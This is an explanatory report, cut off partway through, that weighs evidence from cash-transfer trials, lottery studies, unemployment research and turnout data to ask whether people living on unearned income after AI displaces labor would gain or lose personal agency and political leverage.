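# What evidence on unearned income predicts about human agency after AI displaces labor

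## Why losing economic necessity might weaken human agency

Unearned income is income received without working for it, such as government transfers, dividends, inheritances or prizes. Most working-age adults today live mainly on what they or their families earn. That could change if artificial intelligence (AI) comes to do most paid tasks better or more cheaply than people can. Much of the population might then live on transfers, dividends or shares in the profits of AI. One worry about such an economy is poverty. Another is that people who no longer produce anything others need might lose the power to steer the institutions and AI systems that provide for them.

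A former bookkeeper in that economy receives a monthly payment that covers rent, food and some travel, however they spend their days. The government that sends it collects nearly all its revenue from a handful of companies that own data centers, and would collect just as much if the bookkeeper emigrated. Software processes the permits and drones guard the border. The bookkeeper can still vote. There are serious arguments that this person has more control over their life and government than a bookkeeper had in 2026, and serious arguments that they have less.

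### Having to work and being needed

"Necessity" can mean that a person has to work because they have no other way to pay the rent, or that a person is needed because others would lose something if that person withheld labor, taxes or military service. The term "economic necessity" covers only the second meaning. A surgeon who inherits a fortune no longer has to work, but the hospital still needs surgeons. When a town's only mine closes, nobody there needs a miner, even though the unemployed miners still have to work.

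Most studies change one of these conditions and leave the other roughly unchanged. Lottery winners no longer have to work, but employers would still hire them, and their government still depends on their neighbors' taxes. People who lose their jobs when a plant closes become less needed, but they usually lose income too and keep looking for work. Unlike a lottery, AI could remove both conditions for nearly everyone at about the same time.

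Agency also needs careful definition, because evidence about one level of it is often used in arguments about another. Personal agency is a person's ability to make and carry out choices about their own life, such as leaving a marriage or turning down a job. Civic participation includes acts such as voting, attending meetings, organizing and contacting officials. Political leverage is a group's ability to impose serious consequences on those who govern if they refuse its demands, regardless of how much its members participate. For example, power station operators who never go to a meeting may still have plenty of leverage because a strike would black out their city, while voters in a one-party state may have almost none even if turnout is 99 percent.

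A trial in which cash lets people quit bad jobs is good evidence about personal agency, but it provides very little evidence about whether a government could safely ignore a whole population living on such cash. Likewise, if a government can safely ignore its citizens, that doesn't show that they lack personal agency, because they may have more choices in their private lives than any wage earner.

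### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humans could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step, without any AI system seizing power. AI researchers usually call a machine "aligned" when it does what people want of it. Kulveit and colleagues extend the word to whole societies: a market or a government is aligned to the degree that it satisfies what people want. Their argument has six premises:

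1. Markets, governments and other large social systems now produce outcomes that broadly satisfy human preferences, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems aligned in two ways. They steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and they also supply the labor and thought without which the systems could not function.
3. If AI supplies the labor and thought instead, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
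4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than humans did.
5. The systems affect one another, so that lost influence in the economy, for example, can spread to politics through lobbying.
6. If the drift goes far enough in many systems at once, humans end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to secure their own survival.

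The argument depends largely on the claim that governments behave tolerably because they depend on people, and only partly because people vote. Kulveit and colleagues look at three forms of this dependence. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them educated and productive. A government that recruits its police and soldiers from the population can mistreat that population only up to a point, since the soldiers may refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt. A government also needs officials and judges to carry out its laws, and they use their own judgment. AI that earned the revenue, patrolled the streets and drafted the rulings would weaken all of these constraints, even while elections continued as before.

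The argument depends on whether votes have power in themselves or get it from what voters could do if the government ignored the result. Kulveit and colleagues think a government's dependence on its citizens may matter more than elections do. They support this with history and the example of oil-funded governments, but do not test it themselves. They also admit that the influence people get from being needed is hard to recognize "because we have never seen its absence." That is a fair point, but it also means the central premise needs support from elsewhere.

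Kulveit and colleagues' discussion of redistribution bears most directly on unearned income. Suppose the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a share. People keep their purchasing power, and in the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, they may live in a visibly thriving economy. But the government no longer needs its citizens' productivity or cooperation to raise money, and citizens now depend on the government for their income. Kulveit and colleagues write that "the state would now have gained economic leverage over humans." A transfer that replaces lost wages would thus make people more reliant on an institution that has fewer reasons to listen to them.

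### The intelligence curse

A narrower argument, which writers on AI policy call the intelligence curse, concerns the incentives of whoever receives the revenue. On this account, governments and firms have two reasons to spend money on ordinary people. The spending may pay for itself, as when schools produce workers who later pay more tax, or when parental leave keeps an engineer from joining a competitor. Ordinary people may also be able to threaten the spender's hold on power, through votes or revolt. AI that replaces labor would end the financial return, and AI that also ran surveillance and weapons would make revolt much less of a threat. Parents might still prefer a human teacher for their children, but that preference would not give the government a fiscal reason to fund the school.

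The name comes from the resource curse, the finding that many countries rich in oil or minerals serve their people worse than other countries do. A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents instead of taxes on its citizens. Rent is income above what it takes to keep a resource in use, as when oil sells for far more than it costs to pump. A government with oil wells needs engineers, guards and port workers, but it can neglect everyone else without losing revenue. In the analogy, AI companies correspond to the wells. On this account, a country may avoid the curse if it already has a stable democracy, as Norway did long before it had oil, or if it builds an economy in which human work still matters, though such an economy would be hard to sustain once AI did the work better. Researchers still dispute how much oil has harmed democracy, and the analogy is also limited because AI might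 staff ministries and armies, which oil cannot do.

The strongest form of the intelligence curse argument is that most people will receive no income, because nobody with money will have a reason to pay them. A milder version, in which people are paid but the amount and conditions depend on the payer's goodwill, is more useful for thinking about unearned income. Even this version is incomplete without an explanation of why rich democracies already spend heavily on pensioners, who return little to the treasury. Pensioners' votes may be enough to sustain this spending, though perhaps only while most other voters still work.

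### Independent means as a basis for citizenship

A much older tradition treats having to work as the threat to citizenship. Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that the citizens of the best city should not be craftsmen, traders or farmers, because virtue and political activity both require leisure. Slaves were to provide that leisure, and Aristotle remarked that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. People who must work all day have little time to govern, and democratic Athens addressed this problem by paying citizens to sit on juries and later to attend the assembly, though this was a wage for attendance rather than unearned income.

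Later writers in the republican tradition, which defines freedom as not living at another person's mercy, cared less about leisure than about independence. Thomas Jefferson wrote in *Notes on the State of Virginia* that dependence "begets subservience and venality", and he put his trust in farmers who worked their own land. The English jurist William Blackstone similarly defended property qualifications for voting by arguing that people in a very low position had no will of their own and would vote as someone else told them. This reasoning kept most people from voting. Thomas Paine also valued property, but in *Agrarian Justice* (1797) he proposed giving everyone £15 at twenty-one and £10 a year from fifty, as a right and not as charity.

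In the best-known modern version of this idea, the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person is unfree when somebody else has the power to interfere in their life at will, even if that power goes unused. An employee who cannot afford to quit is therefore unfree even under a kind boss. A basic income, a regular payment to everyone without a work requirement, would let the employee leave. Karl Widerquist, another philosopher, calls this ability the power to say no. If Pettit and Widerquist are right, a former bookkeeper living on a basic income is harder to intimidate than a working one, because they have time to report a crime or join a campaign and nobody can punish them with dismissal for doing so.

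This argument is strong when applied to employers but weaker when applied to whoever pays the income. By Pettit's own test, people whose payments a minister can cut at will have a new master in place of the old one. Republicans such as Pettit and Kulveit and colleagues both fear dependence on a payer who has discretion, but they disagree about whether law can bind a payer who doesn't need the people it pays.

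Historical evidence supports the republicans' case only in part, because the state still needed their model citizen, the independent farmer, to pay taxes and serve in the militia. James Harrington, whose *Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656) shaped much of this tradition, also held that power follows the ownership of land. If the same principle applied to an economy that runs on AI, the owners of the data centers would hold power unless ownership were widespread.

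### How far AI had displaced labor by late 2026

The United States, which has some of the best data, was still far from an economy in which AI has widely displaced labor. Carbonaro (2026), in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*, put unemployment in November at 4.0 percent, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier. Payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month, when economists had mostly expected a gain of more than 90,000, but an aging workforce and lower immigration mean that the country needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment low. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) called AI's effects on the labor market "small and somewhat mixed". Their analysis, done mostly in June, found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

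Employers are blaming AI for more of their layoffs. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 692,510 announced job cuts from January to November 2026, 41 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Employers attributed 142,393 of these cuts, about 21 percent, to AI, according to an article on the Chinese financial site 中财网, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That was 160 percent more than a year before. Even if all of those workers were still looking for a job, they would make up only about 2 percent of the country's 6.9 million unemployed. The figure relies on the reasons employers choose to give, and it leaves out people whom firms would once have hired but now don't.

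The clearest signs of displacement appear in those missing hires. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined payroll records for millions of workers through June 2026 and found no displacement across the economy as a whole. But employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment among their less exposed peers, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. The gap narrows when the analysis controls for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI, so the economists present it as an early indicator, not as proof of cause. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, similarly found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022 because people there take longer to find new jobs, rather than because they lose jobs faster.

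*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed. A US Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), may partly explain this. It found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among the new graduates most exposed to AI, while earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. A graduate who wanted to write software but works in a shop may have lost something to AI without being counted as unemployed.

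Nearly everyone who was needed in 2023 is therefore still needed, so researchers can't yet observe a population that AI has made economically unnecessary. They can, however, test the links in the argument separately by studying people and governments whose situations resemble the AI case in some respect.

| Proposed link | Level of agency | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| When income stops depending on work, people lose direction or gain freedom | Personal agency | Cash transfer trials; studies of lottery winners and of people who lost their jobs |
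| Unearned income changes how much people vote and organize | Civic participation | Voting records of lottery winners and transfer recipients; research on how government programs alter later political behavior |
| Citizens who pay no tax hold government to account less | Civic participation and political leverage | Tax experiments in laboratories and in the field |
| Governments that live on rents concede less to their citizens | Political leverage | Comparisons of countries and regions with and without oil or mineral revenue |
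| A whole population with unearned income becomes dependent on the payer | All three levels | Societies whose citizens already live partly on such income |
| People won political power because rulers needed them | Political leverage | The history of taxation, conscription, strikes and voting rights |
| AI revenue would affect governments as oil revenue does | Political leverage | Comparisons of who controls each resource and how many people it takes to run a state on it |
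| The form of the payment determines who can withhold it | Personal agency and political leverage | Comparisons of cash transfers, public funds and assets that citizens own themselves |

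## What happens to people when income stops depending on work

Researchers have studied the separation of income from work in two ways. Some give people money, or follow people who won it, and record what happens to their jobs, moods and plans. Others follow people who have lost their jobs. The results look hard to reconcile. People with extra money work a little less and often feel somewhat better, at least for a while, but people who lose a job tend to do badly for as long as they are unemployed.

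### A thousand dollars a month for three years

OpenResearch, a nonprofit research group, ran the most detailed American trial of giving people extra money. From November 2020 to October 2023, two charities working with it paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois and $50 a month to a control group of 2,000, with participants assigned to the groups at random. Participants were between 21 and 40 and had low or modest household incomes, averaging about $29,900, so the larger payment raised household income by about 40 percent. The larger payment had no conditions, and people kept receiving it even if they stopped answering surveys. Still, 96 percent of participants answered the last big survey, which is rare for a trial this long.

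*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) combined those surveys with employers' payroll reports and diaries that participants kept on a phone app. Recipients earned about $1,800 less a year than the control group, worked one to two fewer hours a week and were 3.9 percentage points less likely to have a job. Their partners, who received no payments, cut their hours by about as much. Most of the change came from people who left or did not take a main job, perhaps because low-paid jobs seldom let workers choose their hours. The gap grew over the three years and then seemed to narrow as the payments neared their end.

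Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in the time recipients spent on childcare, exercise, looking for work or improving themselves. Recipients stayed out of work slightly longer between jobs, by 0.8 months on a base of 7.8. The jobs they took were no better across 35 measures of quality, including pay, scheduling and treatment by bosses, although supporters of cash payments often predict that a financial cushion will let people hold out for better ones. The data exclude a wage gain of more than 60 cents an hour.

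The results for education and business differ between plans and outcomes. OpenResearch reports that recipients were 14 percent more likely than the control group to say they had pursued education or job training in the final year. But Vivalt and colleagues found no significant effect on degrees, and only a hint that recipients in their twenties studied more. Recipients also became more interested in starting a business and more willing to take financial risks, but they did not start significantly more businesses. In the third year, Black recipients were 26 percent more likely than Black control participants to report ever having started or helped start a business. This could be a real effect on people who had lacked capital, but a single subgroup result is weak evidence when the overall effect is near zero.

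On sense of control, OpenResearch reports that recipients budgeted and planned more, and took more steps towards goals they had set themselves. One recipient valued "not having to ask for help" from her mother with a phone bill. Another said she could for once be picky about jobs. Recipients were also 4.1 percentage points more likely to move to a new home. These changes are modest, but a person who can pay her own phone bill and choose her own neighborhood has more agency than one who can't.

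None of this made people lastingly happier. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, report large reductions in stress and food insecurity that soon wore off, and no improvement in mental health after the first year. Life satisfaction also improved only briefly, and by the end of the trial recipients scored slightly, though not significantly, below the control group. Vivalt and colleagues point to adaptation, meaning that people get used to a better standard of living. Another possible reason is that everyone's earnings rose as the pandemic receded. Control households averaged about $48,200 a year in the later surveys, so the extra money equaled roughly a quarter of their income instead of 40 percent.

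Recipients who gave up some earnings for free time were making a choice they could not afford before, and they kept making it after their mood had returned to normal, so their fading happiness should not be read as a loss of agency. The trial is weaker evidence on whether people lose direction without work, because the great majority of those who would otherwise have had jobs still had them.

### How much less people earn for each extra dollar

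Studies of lottery winners test the effects of larger sums over longer periods. Guido Imbens, Donald Rubin and Bruce Sacerdote surveyed people who had played the Massachusetts lottery in the mid-1980s and compared winners of larger and smaller prizes, reasoning that prize size among winners is a matter of luck. In 2001 they estimated that each extra dollar of unearned income lowered earnings by about 11 cents. For two decades, many economists took this as evidence that unearned income has little effect on work.

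Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, estimated a much larger effect. They linked state lottery prizes from 1999 to 2016 to tax records and followed winners' earnings before and after the win. An extra dollar of unearned income in a year lowered household earnings by about 50 cents. They argue that earlier American studies overstated winners' wealth gains and understated the fall in their earnings, and that the estimates roughly agree once the studies measure the same things. Studies of Swedish and Dutch winners still find noticeably smaller effects, so the national setting seems to matter.

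Suppose a couple earns $70,000 a year and begins to receive another $10,000 without working for it. If they respond as Golosov and colleagues found on average, their earnings fall by $5,000, to $65,000, and their taxes on those earnings fall by about $1,000. They end up with $6,000 more to spend and more free time. Their earnings would fall by $2,900 if they behaved like the households in the OpenResearch trial, whose earnings fell by 29 cents per dollar received, and by $1,100 under the older estimate from Massachusetts.

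A lump sum must first be converted into a yearly amount, because winners save most of it. Golosov and colleagues find that $100 of extra wealth lowers a household's annual earnings by $2.30. A household that spreads the $100 over the thirty-odd years its members expect to live, while the remainder earns interest, has about $4.60 a year to use. Dividing $2.30 by $4.60 gives the 50 cents. Participants in the OpenResearch trial saved almost nothing on balance, so for them the monthly payment itself is close to the right figure to divide by.

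Even the largest of these estimates does not imply that people stop working once they can afford to. If the response stayed proportional, which nobody has tested at such amounts, a household would need unearned income worth twice its earnings before it gave up paid work altogether. Richer winners cut back more than poorer ones, contrary to the common fear that the poor will be the ones to quit. Households in the top quarter of incomes reduced annual earnings by $3.10 per $100 of wealth, and those in the bottom quarter by $1.30.

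The wider set of American pilots is consistent with these findings if the small ones are given less weight. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, covers at least 122 pilots that ran between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 randomized trials with published results on employment, the payments raised employment by an average of 0.8 percentage points, but in the four that paid at least 500 people each, they lowered it by an average of 3.2 points. The four large trials deserve more weight because many of the small ones lost touch with a large share of their participants.

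Lottery winners also stay satisfied for longer than the OpenResearch participants did. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. They reported in 2020 that winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, with no sign that the effect was fading. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were much smaller. A large prize permanently changes what someone owns, whereas the participants in Texas and Illinois knew which month their payments would end.

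### Germany, Finland and Alaska

A German trial complicates that explanation, because its payments also had an end date but its benefits outlasted them. The charity Mein Grundeinkommen paid 107 people €1,200 a month from spring 2021 to spring 2024, while researchers followed 1,580 others who got no such payment. All were aged 21 to 40, had below-average incomes and lived alone when the trial began. In *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) combined mental health, life satisfaction and sense of purpose into one index. During the payments, the index rose by 0.38 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 65th percentile. Eighteen months after the last payment, the gain was still 0.36. Recipients also felt more autonomous, slept longer and spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends.

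They did all this without leaving work. Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Income and Labor Supply*, found no effect on employment, a small and statistically insignificant shift to part-time work, and slightly more enrollment in training or education. The broadcaster DW reported that recipients changed jobs more often than the control group, but the paper found no effect on job changes. Perhaps having the option to leave mattered more than using it. Susann Fiedler, who co-led the trial, says in WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026) that many recipients felt the safety net had strengthened their position at work. This is close to what Widerquist means by the power to say no, and it suggests that people can gain that power without quitting.

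Several differences may explain why German recipients kept their gains when American ones did not. Bohmann and colleagues stress that each German recipient had sole control of the money, whereas the American households had three members on average. Germany also has nearly universal health insurance and a stronger safety net. Savings may matter as well, since they give people money to draw on after the payments stop. German recipients reported saving a third of the payments, which would come to about €14,400 over three years, while the Americans ended with no more net worth than their control group.

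The German result warrants some caution because it comes from 107 recipients drawn from more than two million volunteers, and people who lived alone during a pandemic may have had more to gain than most. The finding about sense of purpose, which bears most directly on the fear that free money leaves people aimless, is the weakest of the main findings. It is only borderline significant if the two groups are compared directly, without adjusting for the recipients' lower starting point, though it shows no sign of people losing direction.

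Finland's trial paid unemployed people €560 a month whether or not they found work. *Partial basic income has positive and no heterogenous effects on mental health* (Hiilamo and Oberndorfer, 2025) found that 16 percent of recipients had poor mental health at the end, against 24 percent of the control group. The control group could draw benefits of the same size, so the gain came less from money than from freedom from conditions. Only 31 percent of recipients and 20 percent of the control group answered the phone survey, so part of the gap could reflect differences in who responded. An earlier study it cites used prescription records, which do not have this problem, and also found a benefit. Recipients used 5 to 12 percent less psychiatric medication, measured in daily doses, though they were no less likely to use any.

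All these trials paid a few people in a labor market that otherwise stayed the same. Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil royalties, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent decades. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that resembled it before the payments began. It found no effect on the share of people with jobs, and a rise of 1.8 percentage points, or 17 percent, in the share working part-time.

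The behavior of Swedish lottery winners suggests that Alaska's dividend should have reduced employment by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think residents' spending of the dividend created enough jobs to offset this. Employment held up best in businesses that serve local customers, such as shops and restaurants, though they call this evidence only suggestive. The dividend may also be too small to make anyone quit, but they point out that an average family receives about $3,900 every year, more than most of the Swedish winners received. If they are right about the spending, the offset depends on businesses meeting new demand by hiring people.

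### Removing the job

The best-known study of a place without work is *Marienthal* (1933), by the social psychologist Marie Jahoda with Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel. Marienthal was an Austrian village that depended on one textile mill, which closed around 1930. When the researchers arrived in late 1931, about three-quarters of its 478 families had nobody in regular work and lived on unemployment benefits that were small and eventually ran out.

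The villagers now had time to read, and the library had stopped charging for loans, yet borrowing fell by about half. Many canceled their newspapers, even those that offered the unemployed a cheaper rate. The researchers timed people from a window and found that men walked more slowly and stopped more often than women, who still had households to run. Men who filled in time sheets could hardly say what they had done between getting up and lunch. The researchers described about 70 percent of families as resigned and under a quarter as unbroken.

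They also recorded that unbroken families had an average of 34 schillings a month per adult, adjusted for children, while the most apathetic families had 19. Later retellings often omit this difference. Poverty and idleness arrived together in Marienthal, so the study can't separate their effects without a comparison group. Families with 60 schillings might have used the library heavily even without work.

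In her later work, Jahoda named five things a job supplies apart from pay: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a share in a common purpose, status and regular activity. A choir or a church can provide some of them. But Jahoda thought employment unusual because it provides all five even on days when a person doesn't feel like working, since people have to turn up to get paid. On her account, people benefit psychologically from having to earn a living, and a monthly payment removes that benefit. Bohmann and colleagues draw on the same theory when they suggest that recipients in Germany did well partly because they kept their jobs.

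In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam, Erin Kelley, Gregory Lane and Fatima Zahra tested the theory directly with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where the law barred refugees from most paid work. One group was given simple paid work for about two months, another received equal cash each week without working, and a control group received neither. Work improved mental wellbeing substantially more than cash alone did. When the researchers offered further work without pay, 66 percent of those who had been working accepted. Because the refugees were desperately poor, their willingness to work for nothing is strong evidence that they wanted more from the job than money.

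In a second Marienthal experiment, which began in 2020, the Austrian employment service offered the village's long-term unemployed a guaranteed job. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) reviews the results alongside those of the German basic income. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner, who evaluated the job program, found that participants gained in income and wellbeing. People who knew a job was coming but had not yet started also reported better wellbeing and a greater sense of status and inclusion, so the structure of a working day can't explain those early gains.

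### Idleness, stigma or being the exception

Much of the apparent conflict between the two literatures arises because they study different changes. The cash trials added money and let people decide whether to keep their jobs, and most did. Job loss takes away income, routine, colleagues and standing together, usually without consent. A small average effect in a cash trial therefore doesn't mean that work is unimportant to people, and the misery of Marienthal doesn't mean that people with a comfortable income would be miserable without work. Work did matter in the refugee experiment, one of the few studies to hold money equal and vary the work.

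Idleness alone probably doesn't explain why joblessness hurts. *Changing Identity* (2014), by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb, used German survey data to show that unemployed people became substantially more satisfied with their lives when they retired, even though their days stayed much as they were. People who retired from a job showed little change in satisfaction. The researchers' explanation is that retired people no longer break the rule that adults of working age should work. This may not account for the whole gain, because retirement also ends the duty to look for jobs and may make income more secure. Finland's results suggest that ending that duty helps too.

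Knabe and Schöb, with Steffen Rätzel and Joachim Weimann, had earlier asked employed and unemployed Germans to reconstruct the previous day hour by hour. The unemployed were less satisfied with their lives and felt worse than the employed while doing similar things. But they also spent more of the day on things people enjoy, and the two groups felt about equally good on average over the day. Joblessness therefore reduced people's satisfaction with their lives more than it worsened how they felt during the day, as one would expect if much of the harm came from failing to live up to a norm.

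That failure seems to feel worse when most other people have jobs. In *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003), the economist Andrew Clark found that unemployed people in Britain, especially men, felt less bad when more people in their region or household were also out of work. If so, being jobless should be easier in an economy where hardly anyone has a job than in a recession. But in the refugee camps, nearly everyone was out of work because of the law, and a small job still helped much more than cash. The camps offered very little else to do, so this result may overstate how much a job would help someone with a car, a university nearby and money for both.

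In rich countries, stigma and the duty to look for work probably account for a large part of the harm of unemployment, and both should weaken if nobody could reasonably expect to find a job. But routine and social contact would not return just because people were no longer blamed for being out of work. How much their loss hurts seems to depend on what else a person has to do and who they can do it with.

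### Retirees, homemakers and aristocrats

People who expect a world without work to go well often point to groups who already live without it, the largest of which is retirees. Stevenson's *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* cites research in which lower-income workers gained a sense of purpose when they retired, which makes sense if their jobs had offered little of it. But retirees stop working at about the same age as their friends, after decades of building savings, skills and a reputation. Most people also think of a pension as earned. A 25-year-old who has never had a job would have none of that history.

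Money alone may not replace the sense of purpose that work can provide. Stevenson shows that richer people and people in richer countries report more satisfaction with life, but that a sense of meaning has no such clear link to income. In surveys from 132 countries, people in poor countries were more likely to say their lives had an important purpose, though this difference disappeared after adjusting for how religious they were. In Japan, a strong sense of purpose was more closely associated with volunteering and community life than with income.

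Stevenson's closest historical parallel is the American homemaker. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners took over much of the labor that had made her skills valuable, but at first standards rose and the workload didn't fall. Mothers in 1965 still did 32 hours of housework a week. Many felt that the work had lost its point, a complaint Betty Friedan made famous in 1963. Women then moved into paid work in huge numbers, which was a good alternative but one that labor-replacing AI would take away.

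The claim about aristocrats has less support. In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Collier examines the memoirs of courtiers who lived in comfort without needing a job, and finds them absorbed in rank, gossip and winning favor with people closer to the monarch. The duc de Saint-Simon, at the court of Louis XIV, spent years on disputes over who could wear what in front of a duke. Collier's gentler example comes from the sociologist Susan Ostrander's 1984 account of upper-class women in an American city who raised money for hospitals and orchestras. They mostly enjoyed it but doubted that it achieved much, and one spoke of "that illusion of being useful."

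Collier thinks people need the respect of others rather than jobs themselves, and that a job lets them earn respect by what they do instead of by whom they know. Where respect depends on belonging to a group, the group tends to police its members. In the working-class Boston neighborhood that Herbert Gans studied in the 1950s, where people had jobs but took little pride in them, boys bullied other boys who did well at school. No cash trial would detect this loss of personal agency, since people who no longer answer to a boss can still have to answer to their relatives. Collier's cases are hand-picked, and she grants that Versailles grew out of centuries of feudal custom that a modern society would not start from.

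A more basic problem with the comparison is that other people still needed these leisured groups economically. They depended on aristocrats as landlords, officers and governors, and the women in Ostrander's study had access to money that hospitals and orchestras wanted. The former bookkeeper living on a monthly payment would have leisure without being economically necessary to anyone.

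## Whether unearned income changes voting and civic participation

In nearly every democracy, richer people vote more than poorer people do. The difference is large even in Sweden, where most people vote. *Pocketbook Politics* (Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues, 2024) reports that turnout in national elections rises from about 65 percent among the poorest Swedes to 95 percent among the richest, and from about 25 to 80 percent in elections to the European Parliament. If money itself produces this difference, a monthly payment to everyone should lead many more people to vote. The payment would raise turnout much less if richer people vote more for some other reason, such as their schooling or habits learned from their parents.

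### Two ways a payment could change participation

Henry Brady, Sidney Verba and Kay Schlozman set out the best-known explanation, the resource model, in 1995. Taking part in politics takes money, time and skill. Voters have to get to a polling station and learn about the candidates, and in many countries they also have to register. Organizing a petition takes free evenings as well. A payment makes all of this easier. Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2018) explain in *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* that it should matter most to poor people, because people who already have the resources to take part gain little from having more money.

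Another explanation is that people learn about government from how a program treats them. In the 1990s the political scientist Joe Soss interviewed Americans on two kinds of benefit. Aid to Families with Dependent Children supported poor parents and gave caseworkers a lot of power over them. Its recipients tended to conclude that government as a whole did not listen to people like them, and they voted less. Recipients of federal disability insurance, which left much less to a caseworker's discretion, did not draw the same conclusion. Political scientists call any effect a program has on the later political behavior of the people it affects policy feedback, and they call the kind Soss described an interpretive effect. Lawrence Mead, another political scientist, argued instead that programs that supervise recipients and push them to look for work should draw them into political life.

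If participation depends on resources, a dollar should have the same effect whether it comes from a charity, a lottery or a government ministry. If it depends on how people interpret a program, the program could raise turnout without making anyone richer, and money with no link to government might have no effect.

### Money with no government behind it

The OpenResearch trial comes close to testing the effect of resources alone, because charities rather than a government paid the $1,000 a month. The researchers set out their political analysis in advance, in *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*, and took registration and turnout from official records rather than participants' recollections. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports no effect on political participation or engagement. The estimates rule out an effect as large as the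 turnout gap normally seen between people whose incomes differ by that amount, but not a small effect. Trust in government, polarization and support for democracy did not change either. Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients worked less, which gave them more time as well as money, but they evidently did not use that time for politics.

The researchers' five rounds of long interviews help explain the result. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that almost all recipients said the money had not changed how much they took part in politics. Those who had become more active usually gave other reasons. One had befriended a politically active woman while volunteering at a health clinic, who then took her to events. People in both groups who avoided politics talked about anger and division, disillusionment, or not knowing enough and having no energy to learn. One recipient had decided that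 "my personal peace is more important." A monthly payment might give someone more energy, but it doesn't make politics less unpleasant to them or lead their friends to invite them to a meeting.

A few attitudes did shift. Recipients felt slightly warmer towards their state's governor and towards both their own and other racial groups, with a change of about 2 points on a 100-point scale for racial groups. OpenResearch attributes this to people in a better mood giving credit to whoever they are asked about. Some evidence also suggests that recipients came to see work as more important for individuals and for society, and as a requirement for getting government help. Three years of unearned income therefore did not weaken the norm that people should work, and may have strengthened it.

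Lottery prizes are often larger, and winners can keep them for good. Brännlund and colleagues matched more than 400,000 Swedish lottery players to the electoral rolls. A prize of $100,000, which would provide about $6,000 a year for twenty years, raised turnout in national elections by an estimated 0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about half a point either way. Since 91 percent of these players voted anyway, turnout had little room to rise. Only 54 percent voted in European elections, which left plenty of room, but the estimated effect was a fall of 0.6 points that could easily be due to chance. Winners were no more likely to run for office. They became more hostile to taxes on wealth, property and inheritance, so the money affected their political views more clearly than their participation.

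Norwegian lottery winners became slightly more likely to vote. Geys and Sørensen (2025), in *The Causal Effect of Affluence on Voter Turnout*, found that a prize of at least 100,000 kroner in the two years or so before an election raised the winner's turnout by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points. Earlier prizes had no clear effect. The median prize was 250,000 kroner, about 60 percent of the median annual income. Norwegians whose incomes differ by that much usually differ in turnout by 9.2 to 13.4 points, so the effect of the money itself is only about an eighth to a fifth of the gap between richer and poorer voters. Most of the effect came from people aged 66 and over, perhaps because money makes it easier for them to keep voting as they age.

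*The Effect of Income on Turnout* follows more than 570,000 American public employees, from custodians to professors, and compares each person's turnout as their pay changed between 2014 and 2020. Although people might treat a salary differently from a prize, here too the effect is at most a fifth of the turnout gap between similar people with different incomes. The pattern of salaries within occupations suggests that people on their way to higher pay vote more before they get it.

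By contrast, White and Markovich, in *More Money, More Turnout?*, linked the pay records of New York City's municipal employees to voting records and found that minimum wage increases raised turnout among low-paid workers by several percentage points. Perhaps additional income matters more to people who have very little, although Geys and Sørensen found no clear difference between poorer and richer lottery winners. The raise also came from a political decision, which may matter because it gave these workers a reason to connect the money with voting that lottery winners lack.

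### The same money with fewer conditions

For most recipients, Finland's basic income experiment changed the rules attached to a payment but not the amount, almost the opposite of the OpenResearch trial. The national benefits agency chose 2,000 recipients at random from about 175,000 unemployed Finns aged 25 to 58 and paid them from January 2017 to December 2018. The control group lost their benefits when they found a job and could lose them if they stopped looking for one, whereas recipients kept their €560 a month in either case. The law made participation compulsory, so recipients had not volunteered.

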